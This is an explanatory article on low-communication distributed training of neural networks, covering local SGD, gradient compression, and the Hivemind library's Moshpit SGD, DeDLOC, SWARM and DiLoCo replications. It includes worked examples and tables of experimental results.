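# Hivemind, DiLoCo and low-communication distributed training

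## Why slow links hinder training, and two ways to send less

Low-communication distributed training is a family of methods for training one neural network on computers connected only by slow links, such as home machines on the internet or data centres in different countries. Hivemind, an open-source library that the Learning@home researchers began in 2020, lets many unreliable machines train a model together. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of the same name for distant groups of machines, in which each group trains separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Later methods such as DeMo compress the messages that machines send.

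In standard training, every machine exchanges a message the size of the whole model at every step. Outside a data centre, this exchange takes far longer than the computation, and all of this work addresses that problem.

### Data-parallel training and all-reduce

A neural network has a large number of adjustable values called weights. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, measures the error of the network's predictions (the loss), and computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Language models mostly use Adam or AdamW, which also scale each weight's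 adjustment based on its recent gradients.

In data-parallel training, several workers split each batch. A worker is a machine, or a tightly connected group of machines, with its own copy of the whole model. Each worker computes a gradient on its part of the batch, then the workers average their gradients and apply the same average. Their copies therefore stay identical, and each update matches what one machine would compute from the full batch.

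The simplest way to average gradients is through a central parameter server, but that server must receive a full gradient from every worker and soon becomes the bottleneck. Most systems use all-reduce, which lets the workers compute the average without a server. *Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) describes its simplest form, butterfly all-reduce. Each of the N workers cuts its gradient into N chunks. Worker 1 collects and averages everyone's first chunk, worker 2 everyone's second chunk, and so on. Each worker then sends its averaged chunk to all the others.

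For a gradient of S bytes, each worker sends N−1 chunks of S/N bytes while collecting and another N−1 while distributing. It uploads 2S(N−1)/N bytes in total and downloads the same amount. With more than a few workers, this is close to 2S. The gradient has one entry per weight, so each worker uploads about twice the model's size per exchange, however many others take part.

### How long the workers wait

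Let s be the time a worker takes to compute one step, C the time one exchange takes, and H the number of steps between exchanges, called the synchronization interval. If workers stop computing while they exchange, each cycle takes H·s + C, and they spend a fraction C/(H·s + C) of it waiting. Ordinary data-parallel training has H = 1.

A hypothetical model with one billion 16-bit weights takes up 2 gigabytes, and each worker uploads about 4 gigabytes per exchange. In this example, a step takes 5 seconds.

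| Upload speed | Time of one exchange | Waiting, H = 1 | Waiting, H = 50 | Waiting, H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 100 Mbit/s | 320 s | 98.5% | 56% | 11% |
| Ordinary cloud, 1 Gbit/s | 32 s | 86% | 11% | 1.3% |
| Data centre, 400 Gbit/s | 0.08 s | 1.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At H = 1, the home worker computes for only 5 seconds out of every 325. A run of 100,000 steps would take more than a year, of which less than six days would be computation. The cloud machine does better but is still idle for most of the time its owner pays for.

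The share of time spent waiting depends only on the ratio of C to H·s, so making the interval ten times longer helps exactly as much as making the message ten times smaller. Larger batches would also help, because they make each step longer, but *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) notes that several groups had reported worse results once batches grew too large.

### Exchanging less often

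In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) present federated averaging, a method for training a model on data that never leaves people's phones. They expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and computation to be a negligible constraint by comparison. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone takes many SGD steps on its own data and sends back the updated model weights. The server then averages these to produce the next model, giving more influence to phones with more data.

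In their simulations, a small image classifier reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 rounds, while ordinary SGD took 99,000 steps, each of which would need an exchange. A next-word predictor, trained on posts from more than 500,000 authors, grouped by author, reached its target in 35 rounds, compared with 820 when sending one gradient per round.

Whether averaging the weights of separately trained networks works can depend on the weights they start from. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition networks trained on different small datasets. When the two started from different random weights, the averaged network performed badly. When they started from the same weights, the averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network. Federated averaging meets this condition by restarting every phone from a common model each round. Even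 so, a model trained on Shakespeare's text stopped improving or diverged when local training ran very long between rounds.

Local SGD applies the same idea to workers that aren't phones. All workers take H steps alone, average their weights and repeat. With H = 1, this is ordinary data-parallel SGD. Stich proved that for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), K workers still give a K-fold speedup if H grows no faster than the square root of T/K, where T is the number of steps. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, so the theorem supports the method but can't be used to choose H for a language model.

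Drift limits how large H can be. Between exchanges, workers see different examples and take different steps, so each computes its later gradients at weights the others don't share. Stich bounds the mean squared distance between a worker's weights and the average by 4η²G²H², where η is the learning rate and G bounds the typical size of a gradient. The bound grows with H² because a worker whose steps all pointed the same way would travel a distance of about H·η·G. Workers drift even when they all draw from the same data, and they drift further when their data differ, because each also moves towards weights that suit its own examples.

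*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) relates drift to the final error. In the best bound for convex losses, the part of the error due to drift shrinks as 1/(H^(1/3)·R^(2/3)), where R is the number of rounds. If the total number of steps H·R is fixed, that part grows with the cube root of H, so making the interval eight times longer doubles it.

#### The pseudo-gradient and momentum

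*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) rewrote the averaging step in a form that most later methods adopted. If x is the shared weights before a round, subtracting each worker's final weights from x and averaging the differences gives the pseudo-gradient, g. Replacing x with the average of the workers' models is the same as setting x to x − g, which is one SGD step with a learning rate of 1. This form also allows other learning rates and other optimizers in place of SGD. An inner optimizer makes each worker's own steps, and an outer optimizer applies the pseudo-gradient to the shared model. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) traces the idea to earlier work on speech recognition and meta-learning.

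The most important outer rule here is momentum. It keeps a running sum u, replaces it each round with μu + g, and moves the weights by γu, where γ is the outer learning rate and μ is a number between 0 and 1. Movements that keep their direction from round to round build up, while those that flip sign mostly cancel. If g stayed constant, the step would grow toward γg/(1−μ), which is ten times γg for μ = 0.9. Khaled and colleagues proved that momentum does multiply the outer step in this way for convex losses.

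Momentum adds no traffic, because every worker can compute the same u from the average it already has. Wang, Tantia and colleagues (2019) tested it in *SlowMo* on ImageNet image classification, with 32 servers and 12 local steps. Accuracy rose from 69.94% to 73.24%, compared with 76.00% for all-reduce at every step, so momentum recovered a little more than half of the accuracy lost to local training.

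With language models, the gain from momentum depends heavily on H. Khaled and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on four workers and measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). At H = 50, plain averaging gave 17.75 and Nesterov momentum, a common variant, gave 16.38. At H = 2,000, momentum was slightly worse, with 18.36 against 18.11 for plain averaging. Momentum is also sensitive to the outer learning rate. A rate of 1.0 worked well at 150 million parameters, but at 400 million perplexity stayed above 30 until the rate was lowered to 0.7. At one billion parameters, even with the fairly short interval of H = 50, momentum reached 12.51 and plain averaging 13.67, both worse than the 11.34 from data-parallel training with the same total computation.

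### Sending less in each exchange

Gradient compression shrinks each message without changing how often workers communicate. Quantization rounds each gradient entry to fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts traffic fourfold, and the most extreme version sends only the sign, which takes one bit per entry. Top-k selection sends the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their positions, and treats the rest as zero.

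Most weights in a network form matrices, so workers can use low-rank approximation to send two thin matrices whose product approximates the gradient matrix. A 1,000-by-1,000 gradient matrix has a million entries. A 1,000-by-2 matrix and a 2-by-1,000 matrix have a product of the same shape but hold only 4,000 numbers in total, 250 times fewer. *PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019) finds such factors with little computation. Every worker multiplies its gradient matrix M by the same thin matrix Q, kept from the previous step. The workers average the products by all-reduce and make the columns of the result perpendicular to each other, which gives a thin matrix P. Each worker then multiplies the transpose of M by P, and a second all-reduce averages these products into the new Q. The workers use P times the transpose of the new Q as an approximation of the average gradient.

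Their method suits all-reduce because the compressed messages can be added together on the way. Top-k messages can't be added like this because each worker picks different positions, so every worker has to gather everyone else's list. On 16 graphics processors with a 10 Gbit/s network, rank-2 compression cut the data each worker sent per pass through CIFAR-10 from 1,023 to 8 megabytes and shortened a step from 312 to 239 milliseconds. Accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 94.3% without compression. Top-k at the same volume reached 93.6% and took 411 milliseconds per step, which was slower than no compression. On a home link, where sending data takes most of the time, top-k would very likely be faster than uncompressed training. Too much compression can make the model worse. On a language task, rank 1 worsened perplexity from 91 to 102, and only rank 4 restored it.

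#### Error feedback

Rounding and dropping entries can repeatedly push training in the wrong direction. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. Suppose a weight's gradient is 4 in a quarter of the batches and −1 in the rest. The average gradient is +0.25, so the weight should fall. But the average of the signs is −0.5, so a method that sends only signs makes the weight rise.

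Each worker can correct for this by storing whatever compression left out and adding it to the next message, a technique that goes back to a 2014 method named 1-bit SGD. Suppose a worker's update, already multiplied by the learning rate, is (8, 5, −4, 1) at every step, and the worker may send only its largest entry.

| Step | Update plus stored error | Sent | Stored for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 5, −4, 1) | (8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 5, −4, 1) |
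| 2 | (8, 10, −8, 2) | (0, 10, 0, 0) | (8, 0, −8, 2) |
| 3 | (16, 5, −12, 3) | (16, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 5, −12, 3) |
| 4 | (8, 10, −16, 4) | (0, 0, −16, 0) | (8, 10, 0, 4) |

Without the stored error, the worker would send 8 for the first weight four times, and the other three weights would never change. With it, the worker has sent (24, 10, −16, 0) after four steps and still holds (8, 10, 0, 4). These add up to (32, 20, −16, 4), exactly four times the update. The worker sends nothing for the fourth weight until that weight's total is the largest in magnitude.

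Real gradients change from step to step, so a late entry is slightly out of date. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this does little harm when the loss is smooth. If each message carries at least a fraction δ of the update (in squared length), the harm becomes negligible after on the order of 1/δ² steps. For δ = 0.01, that is about 10,000 steps in the worst case, so extreme compression may suit long runs better than short ones.

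Compression and local steps can be used together, since a pseudo-gradient is a list of numbers that can be compressed. *Qsparse-local-SGD* (2019) combined local steps with quantization, top-k selection and error feedback. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training across four sites and a hub. With 4 bits per value, the loss was 1.8% worse than over a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86% worse after 640. The gap grew because the hub applied its exact update while the sites applied rounded copies, so their models slowly diverged. The gap disappeared once the hub applied the same rounded update that it sent out. The network had only 22,000 weights, so the mechanism is more informative than the percentages.

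### Difficulties other than bandwidth

A run that sends very little can still fail because workers disappear, which C/(H·s + C) doesn't account for. A volunteer may close a laptop, or a cloud company may reclaim a cheap machine. Ryabinin and colleagues stress that in a plain all-reduce, a single missing participant stalls all the rest. Longer intervals between exchanges make such stalls rarer, but a worker that crashes just before an exchange loses up to H steps of work. If the software can go on without the missing worker, short absences do little harm. In Reddy's simulation, missing 2% of rounds had no clear effect, while missing about a quarter of them in long outages raised the loss by 16%.

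Workers also differ in speed. If one needs 5 seconds per step and another needs 10, and both must finish H steps before they average, the faster worker idles half the time, whatever H is. The slower worker can take fewer steps per round, or workers can exchange updates without waiting for each other, but some updates will then be computed from older weights.

Every method so far also assumes that each worker has enough memory for the whole model. With 32-bit numbers, Adam needs 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and two running averages. A billion weights therefore take 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card, but a hundred billion take 1.6 terabytes. Douillard and colleagues note that a worker that is itself a data centre can divide the model among its machines over fast internal cables. A volunteer with one card could only divide the model with other volunteers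 over slow links. The machines would then have to exchange intermediate results within every step, and neither synchronising less often nor compressing gradients reduces that traffic.

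## What Hivemind built before DiLoCo

The Hivemind researchers first tried to get around the memory limits of home computers by dividing one enormous model among them. They spent 2021 on smaller models that each worker could hold in full, then returned to divided models in 2023. They developed the library alongside these projects, and its parts outlasted some of the training methods.

### Learning@home and the distributed hash table

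In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020), Ryabinin and Gusev proposed a system called Learning@home. They planned for between a thousand and a million home computers on 100 Mbit/s connections, and expected 5–20% of them to fail at least once a day. If each machine held an indispensable piece of the model, training would hardly ever run, so they chose a mixture-of-experts network, which can temporarily lose pieces and keep training.

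A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function that picks a few of them for each input. The layer's output is a weighted average of the chosen experts' outputs. In Learning@home, each volunteer hosts as many experts as their hardware allows. If a chosen expert doesn't respond in time, the worker leaves it out and rescales the other weights so they still add up to 1.

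Scoring each of a million experts separately would take too long, so Ryabinin and Gusev arranged the experts in a grid. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, the gating function computes 2,000 scores, one for each row and column, and ranks each expert by the sum of its row and column scores.

The worker must also find the computer that hosts each chosen expert. Learning@home does this with a distributed hash table (DHT), a lookup table that many computers store jointly, with no central server. Each entry pairs a key, such as an expert's grid position, with a value, such as the network address of its host. Every computer stores part of the table and the addresses of a few other computers, which direct it towards the entry it needs. The number of addresses each computer keeps and the number of requests per lookup both grow with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network of a million computers needs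 only about twice as many of each as a network of a thousand. Hosts regularly renew their entries and save their experts' latest weights in the table, so another volunteer can take over when a host leaves.

Replies over home connections are slow, so each worker keeps many batches in progress at once. By the time a gradient reaches an expert, other workers may have changed that expert's weights. Ryabinin and Gusev argued that this does less harm than in an ordinary network, because two inputs usually go to different experts.

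The tests of Learning@home were small and mostly simulated. On four graphics cards, Learning@home barely slowed as artificial delays approached 200 milliseconds, while conventional training of a divided model slowed sharply. A test on three cloud machines in the United States and Europe gave similar results. Finding the four best experts took 0.32 seconds with 100 computers in the DHT and 0.76 seconds with 10,000.

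They also trained a 256-expert language model on WikiText-2, a small text dataset, with one-second delays and 10% of requests failing. The failures improved the result, probably because leaving out random experts reduced overfitting. With much more text, that benefit would probably disappear. Bandwidth was a more serious obstacle, because experts exchange intermediate results with workers at every step. The speed tests used 100–200 Mbit/s, about as much as a good home connection offered.

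### Moshpit SGD

In Moshpit SGD (2021), every worker holds the whole model, but averaging across workers is difficult because they keep dropping out. If each of 1,000 workers has a 0.5% chance of failing during an all-reduce, only about one attempt in 150 succeeds. Ryabinin and colleagues replaced the single large all-reduce with several rounds of averaging in small groups, and changed the groups between rounds.

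Suppose nine workers hold the numbers 1 to 9, whose average is 5.

| Round | Groups | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6), (7, 8, 9) | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 8, 8, 8 |
| 2 | (2, 5, 8), (2, 5, 8), (2, 5, 8) | 5 for every worker |

Each group in round 2 has one member from each group in round 1, so every worker reaches the exact average without exchanging data with more than two others at a time. Suppose the worker holding 9 disconnects in round 1. The other two workers in its group skip the round and keep 7 and 8, while the remaining six finish as before. In round 2, the groups average (2, 5, 7), (2, 5, 8) and (2, 5), which gives 4.67, 5 and 3.5. The true average of the eight remaining workers' original values is 4.5, and further rounds bring the results closer to it.

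Workers form groups without a coordinator. Each worker writes its address in the DHT under its group's key and finds the other members there. In butterfly all-reduce, each member averages a different chunk of the vector, and the chunk's number determines the worker's next group, so two workers who have just shared a group always move to different ones.

With groups of M workers, d rounds give the exact average for M^d workers, so 1,024 workers in groups of 32 need two rounds. Ryabinin and colleagues also proved that when N workers are randomly split into r groups, each round multiplies the mean squared distance from the true average by (r−1)/N + r/N², on average. For random pairs, this factor is about one half, however many workers take part.

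The training algorithm built on this averaging is local SGD, but it averages within the small groups instead of using a full all-reduce. In an ImageNet test on 81 graphics cards of three kinds, it was over 30% faster than the best competing method, in which workers pass their weights to a few neighbours at a time.

#### The ALBERT test

A second experiment came closer to volunteer conditions. Ryabinin and colleagues trained ALBERT-large, a language model with only 18 million weights because its layers share them. They used 66 rented graphics cards on three continents, with links of 100 to 1,500 Mbit/s. The providers could reclaim the cards at any moment, and between 30 and 66 were active at a time. Together the workers processed 4,096 examples, averaged their results in two rounds, and then repeated the process.

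Training failed to converge when the workers only averaged their weights. The likely cause was the optimizer, LAMB, which keeps running averages of past gradients, as Adam does. Each worker built these averages from its own examples, so the optimizers drifted apart even though the workers averaged their weights at every exchange. To fix this, the workers recovered a pseudo-gradient after averaging and used it to update their optimizers' running averages.

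Training then ran 1.5 times faster than on a single cloud server with eight V100 cards and reached the same final loss, within the margin of error. The scattered cards had almost three times the server's raw computing power when all were present, but lost much of that advantage to absences and communication. They also cost less per hour to rent. A full cycle took 10–22 seconds. Because the workers communicated after every shared batch, the experiment supports the group averaging but provides little evidence about long periods of separate training.

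### DeDLOC and sahajBERT

When volunteers come and go, the batch size and the age of the gradients can change during a run, and both can affect the final model. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021) introduced DeDLOC, a method that removes most of this variation. It fixes a very large batch size in advance, for example 32,768 images. Each worker computes gradients at its own pace, and the workers keep a joint count in the DHT. When the count reaches the batch size, they average their gradients and make one update.

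In DeDLOC, a laptop might contribute 50 examples to a batch and a server 5,000, but mathematically this is still ordinary synchronous training. In practice, Diskin and colleagues departed from it only by having workers start on the next batch while they exchange gradients from the last, so each gradient is one update old. The synchronization interval stays at H = 1, and DeDLOC reduces communication only by making each step longer. It therefore suits only models that train well with very large batches.

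DeDLOC also divides the work of averaging according to each worker's connection. Plain all-reduce gives every worker an equal share, so the slowest link holds everyone back. About twice a minute, DeDLOC solves a small optimization problem to divide the work so that the slower of two steps, computing a batch's gradients and averaging them, runs as fast as possible. A machine with a good connection and no graphics card may be assigned only averaging. With eight workers on 1 Gbit/s and sixteen on 200 Mbit/s, this made averaging 1.9 times faster than all-reduce.

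In another test, 16 cloud workers trained about 2.5 times slower on links of 50–200 Mbit/s than on 25 Gbit/s links. Dividing the averaging work among the workers according to their bandwidth raised the slow group's speed by about 47%. Adding four helpers without graphics cards and eight part-time workers brought it to 74% of the fast group's speed, though the fast group had no such help.

Diskin and colleagues then recruited 30 Bengali-speaking volunteers and 10 other participants to train sahajBERT, a version of ALBERT-large for Bengali. They chose Bengali because it has over 230 million native speakers but few language models of its own. The volunteers contributed 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once. Many volunteers followed instructions for using free cloud services. The researchers supplemented the volunteers' devices with 16 interruptible cloud machines.

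Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight V100 cards. The two runs' learning curves were virtually identical step for step, as they should be if DeDLOC is equivalent to ordinary training. sahajBERT scored 95.5 on recognising names in text, compared with 96.5 for XLM-R Large, a model for 100 languages that had been trained on 500 data-centre cards. It did better than XLM-R Large on classifying news articles, with 92.0% against 90.1%. On both tasks, it also beat two smaller models that cover Bengali.

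These are good results for a model with 17 million weights, given that XLM-R Large has 560 million. The small size made the run possible on ordinary connections. The average volunteer device used 6.95 gigabytes of traffic per hour, or about 15 Mbit/s. Volunteers training a model with a billion weights would have to send roughly 60 times as much per exchange, and the model would not fit on many of their GPUs.

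### SWARM

In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) went back to dividing the model between machines. They wanted a method that wasn't limited to mixtures of experts, and judged that Learning@home needed at least 1 Gbit/s. They started from pipeline parallelism, which cuts a network into stages of consecutive layers. Each machine runs one stage and sends its outputs, called activations, to the next machine. Gradients later travel back the same way. In a conventional pipeline, training stops if any machine fails.

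In SWARM, several workers hold copies of each stage. Separate programs called trainers send each small batch through the stages and give faster machines more work. If a worker fails, the trainer temporarily stops using it and sends the batch to another worker at the same stage. Every few minutes, a worker from the least busy stage moves to the busiest one and downloads that stage's current weights. Workers at the same stage average their gradients once they have together processed a batch of a fixed size, as in DeDLOC.

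Moving workers between pipeline stages matters more as a run goes on. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated these moves using 32 hours of records of real machines joining and leaving. In the last hour, the pipeline ran at 45% of the best possible speed when workers stayed in their stages, compared with 89% when one worker could move every five minutes.

Activations still have to cross the network in every step, but with larger layers this takes a smaller share of the time. In a simplified model where the data and the layer are both n-by-n matrices, multiplying them takes about n³ operations, and the result to be sent contains n² numbers. Doubling n multiplies the computation by eight but the data sent by only four. At 500 Mbit/s, V100 cards were busy 18% of the time with layers the size of those in BERT, an early language model, and 82% with layers the size of GPT-3's. With a 100-millisecond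 delay, these figures fell to 3% and 60%.

For the main experiment, they trained a language model with 1.01 billion weights on 400 interruptible T4 cards for about four weeks. Its learning curve was similar to that of ordinary data-parallel training on 128 A100 cards. The model had three stages, and the 16 layers in each stage shared one set of weights. It therefore took as much computation as a model with 13 billion weights, but workers averaged gradients for only about a billion weights. The workers also rounded activations and gradients to 8 bits.

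With shared weights, the T4 cards reached 92% of the speed that an infinitely fast network would allow, but with ordinary layers they reached only 46%, so the result depended heavily on the choice of model. Ryabinin and colleagues describe the run as using less than 200 Mbit/s, but their measurements show that a T4 needs about 318 Mbit/s of upload and 398 Mbit/s of download to stay busy, plus roughly 100 Mbit/s for averaging and other traffic. A 200 Mbit/s connection would probably leave the card idle part of the time.

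Hivemind's part in SWARM is only partly documented. Ryabinin and colleagues used Hivemind 0.8.15 to measure GPU utilization and expected similar results from other software. The four-week run used a DHT and group averaging of the kind Hivemind provides, but their description of the run's training setup does not mention the library.

### What the library supplies

Hivemind's *Quick Start* describes the library as "a set of building blocks for decentralized training". They are separate from the rules for when workers exchange data and what they do with the average. Moshpit SGD averages weights, DeDLOC averages gradients from a batch of fixed size, and SWARM sends activations between pipeline stages, but in all three, workers have to find each other and keep training when some leave.

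The distributed hash table (DHT) lets workers find each other and share small pieces of information, such as how many examples the group has processed. The averaging code forms groups and keeps running when a member leaves. A worker can join late or rejoin by downloading the current weights and optimizer state from any up-to-date worker. The library can also host parts of a model on different machines, as in Learning@home, and compress the data sent between them.

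Home routers create a further difficulty because they usually block incoming connections. Diskin and colleagues describe three ways around this. A third computer can help two workers connect directly, or it can relay all their traffic. If neither works, the blocked worker only makes outgoing connections, so it can send its gradients to others but can't average theirs.

Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, built the software for its 7.5-billion-weight model Node0 on Hivemind. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the company, with its limited resources, could not have built it without Hivemind. Pluralis kept the DHT but had to split it by stage when it became a bottleneck. It replaced Moshpit averaging, which took several rounds, often failed to form groups, and assumed 50–100 workers per stage, far more than Node0 usually had. The new version uses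 a single all-reduce round and accepts a partial average if a worker leaves. Pluralis also corrected Hivemind's PowerSGD compression, which updated its stored error even when an exchange had failed.

### The library in 2026

Hivemind is still available but changes little. Its page on PyPI, the main repository of Python software, dates version 1.1.12 to 3 January 2026, and no newer version had appeared by mid-November (*hivemind 1.1.12*, 2026). The repository-tracking site pt-edge (2026) recorded the last change on 11 January and none in the 30 days before 11 April. Hivemind's documentation still describes the library as in active development, which these records hardly support.

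GitPedia's *Hivemind*, an automatic copy of the project's own description from June 2026, lists several projects that used the library. Most are finished training runs, such as those for sahajBERT and the Arabic model CALM. The list also includes Petals, which runs and fine-tunes models with over 100 billion weights on volunteers' machines. Petals' code depended on Hivemind in 2024. That year, the company Prime Intellect also used the library for *OpenDiLoCo*, its open-source version of DiLoCo.

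There is less evidence that current projects use Hivemind. Node0 ran in September 2025, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* credits SWARM for the routing in Node0's successor, Agora, without mentioning Hivemind. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* describes a system in which volunteers' models learn from each other's answers and Hivemind carries the messages between them, but by November 2026 Gensyn had paused the system and was running no official swarms.

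## DiLoCo and its replication on Hivemind

DeDLOC and SWARM exchanged gradients less often only by enlarging the batch, and the workers still made every update together. In DiLoCo, each worker makes hundreds of updates alone before exchanging anything. Douillard and colleagues designed the method for a few computing clusters in different locations, so a worker is typically a group of machines with fast internal links rather than a home computer.

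### The algorithm

Training starts from shared weights θ, which can be random or partly trained. Each of the k workers has its own portion of the training data. One round has four steps:

1. Every worker copies θ.
2. Worker i makes H steps with AdamW on its own data, which turn its copy into θᵢ.
3. The workers average their changes to obtain the pseudo-gradient, Δ = (1/k) · Σ(θ − θᵢ).
4. The outer optimizer, Nesterov momentum, updates a running sum, u ← μu + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ ← θ − γ(Δ + μu).

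Douillard and colleagues settled on H = 500, an outer learning rate γ of 0.7 and a momentum μ of 0.9. Step 4 gives Nesterov's rule as the PyTorch training library computes it. Ordinary momentum would move the weights by γu. Compared with ordinary momentum, Nesterov's version gives the newest pseudo-gradient 1.9 times as much influence and older ones slightly less, so it reacts faster when the direction changes. In the first round, the shared weights move by 1.33 times the average of the workers' changes.

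Plain averaging and Adam both did worse as outer optimizers, and Adam was also unstable.

The workers never exchange AdamW's running averages. Synchronising them would triple the traffic, and in a test it brought no significant improvement. That result is a little surprising given Moshpit SGD's ALBERT run, where plain weight averaging probably failed because the optimizer averages diverged. The two experiments used different models and inner optimizers, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

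### The 2023 results

The main test trained a language model with 150 million weights on C4, a large collection of web text. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight workers continued for 64,000 steps, in 128 rounds of 500. Douillard and colleagues made the task harder by sorting the text into clusters of similar documents and giving each worker a different cluster. They compared DiLoCo with three other ways of continuing from the same point.

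| Method | Computation | Time, ignoring exchanges | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, 8× batch | 8× | 1× | Every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 8× | 1× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8× updates | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than data-parallel training with the same computation, which is surprising for a method that only removes communication. Part of the gain probably comes from the outer optimizer, which the data-parallel baseline lacked. A single worker's final perplexity also improved when it applied the outer step to its own weights every 500 steps. The baseline's settings may also have been poorly chosen, since Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer optimizer but not the inner settings, and larger batches often need a different learning rate.

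The interval between exchanges mattered less than earlier work on local SGD had suggested. Raising the interval H from 50 to 1,000 steps cut traffic to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9%. The workers' pseudo-gradients also became more alike as H grew from 250 to 1,000. Douillard and colleagues suspect that the noise of individual batches cancels out over many steps, leaving a direction that the workers largely share.

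They also simulated an unreliable network in which each worker had a 50% chance of missing each round's exchange and, if it did, continued from its own weights. Perplexity spiked at times but ended only 2.1% higher than with perfect communication. In other runs, the number of workers changed partway through. Going from four workers to eight gave about the same result as going from eight to four, so the total computation mattered more than its timing. Dropping half of the pseudo-gradient's entries before averaging raised perplexity by 0.39%, which suggested that DiLoCo would combine well with compression.

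Adding workers helped much less. Going from 8 workers to 64 took eight times the computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Douillard and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with DiLoCo's lower compute efficiency. A single worker making eight times as many updates used the same computation as eight DiLoCo workers and reached 14.72. All their workers ran at the same speed, and their largest model had 400 million weights, about a thousandth the size of the leading models of the time. They expected DiLoCo to do even better on larger models but had not tested this.

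### What was new in DiLoCo

In their review of earlier work, Douillard and colleagues write that the Moshpit SGD and DeDLOC papers applied local SGD to language models "but without outer optimization". This is wrong for DeDLOC, which keeps H = 1, so its workers take no local steps and an outer optimizer would have nothing to do.

The description fits Moshpit SGD better, since its main algorithm is local SGD. But the description leaves out the ALBERT run, in which Ryabinin and colleagues used pseudo-gradients to repair the workers' existing optimizer. DiLoCo has a separate outer optimizer with its own momentum and learning rate, and its workers train alone for much longer.

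None of DiLoCo's components was new. Federated averaging already used long periods of local training, and SlowMo had added momentum to the averaged result. Douillard and colleagues also credit FedMom, a 2020 method that used Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer. FedMom's experiments used a small recurrent language model and two workers, which ran plain SGD locally and communicated every 20 steps.

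DiLoCo's new finding was that AdamW as the inner optimizer, Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer and hundreds of local steps work together on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. This was not obvious in 2023, because a large study of image classification had found that local SGD lost accuracy with as few as eight local steps, with 16 or more workers, or without an initial period of ordinary training. DiLoCo worked with 1,000 local steps and with 64 workers, and starting from random weights raised perplexity by only about 0.1 points.

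### OpenDiLoCo

Prime Intellect released OpenDiLoCo in July 2024 in two versions. The shorter one is about 180 lines of PyTorch and uses NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. NCCL can't connect machines across networks that use address translation, where many computers share one public address, so this version can't generally run over the internet.

The other version uses Hivemind for all traffic between workers, which lets DiLoCo tolerate poor connections and workers joining or leaving, without a central coordinator. Prime Intellect also combined the inner and outer optimizers into a single Hivemind-style optimizer, so that DiLoCo could work in existing training programs that expect only one. The published experiments all used a fixed set of workers, so they didn't test how well the system handled workers leaving.

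The replication followed DiLoCo's settings but used a slightly different architecture, Llama, and started from random weights. Prime Intellect then repeated the test on a model with 1.1 billion weights, nearly three times the size of the largest model in DeepMind's DiLoCo experiments.

| Method | 150 million weights, 8 workers | 1.1 billion weights, 4 workers |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 16.17 | 11.85 |
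| Data-parallel, same computation as DiLoCo | 13.68 | 10.52 |
| DiLoCo, H = 125 | – | 10.76 |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 13.73 | 11.14 |

At 150 million weights, DiLoCo matched data-parallel training but did not beat it. The larger batch lowered the data-parallel baseline's perplexity by 2.5 points, compared with 0.9 in DeepMind's test. It is unclear why, but the difference adds to the suspicion that DeepMind's baseline was weak.

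DiLoCo also caught up with data-parallel training only at the end of the 88,000 steps. After 44,000 steps, eight DiLoCo workers were still well behind, and Prime Intellect concluded that four workers would be more efficient for a run of that length. Extra workers improved the final model but did little to speed up early training.

At 1.1 billion weights, DiLoCo with H = 500 achieved about half the improvement that data-parallel training gained from the extra computation, and with H = 125 it achieved about four fifths. Prime Intellect points out that each worker's batch was four times larger than in the small test, so 125 steps covered as much text as 500 had before. By that measure, H = 125 is the fairer comparison, but that model's perplexity was still 2.3% worse than the baseline's. The run also stopped at 44,000 steps, when the H = 500 model was still catching up.

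#### The run across four sites

To test DiLoCo over real connections, Prime Intellect trained the 1.1-billion-weight model on four workers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each worker had eight H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre graphics cards at the time. The links between workers carried 127 to 935 Mbit/s. The workers sent pseudo-gradients as 16-bit numbers, which halved the traffic. In the smaller model, doing this had made no noticeable difference to perplexity.

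With H = 500, the workers trained for about 67.5 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 5 minutes on average, so they lost 6.9% of the time to exchanges. One step took about 8.1 seconds, so exchanging after every step over the same links would have left the workers waiting 97% of the time.

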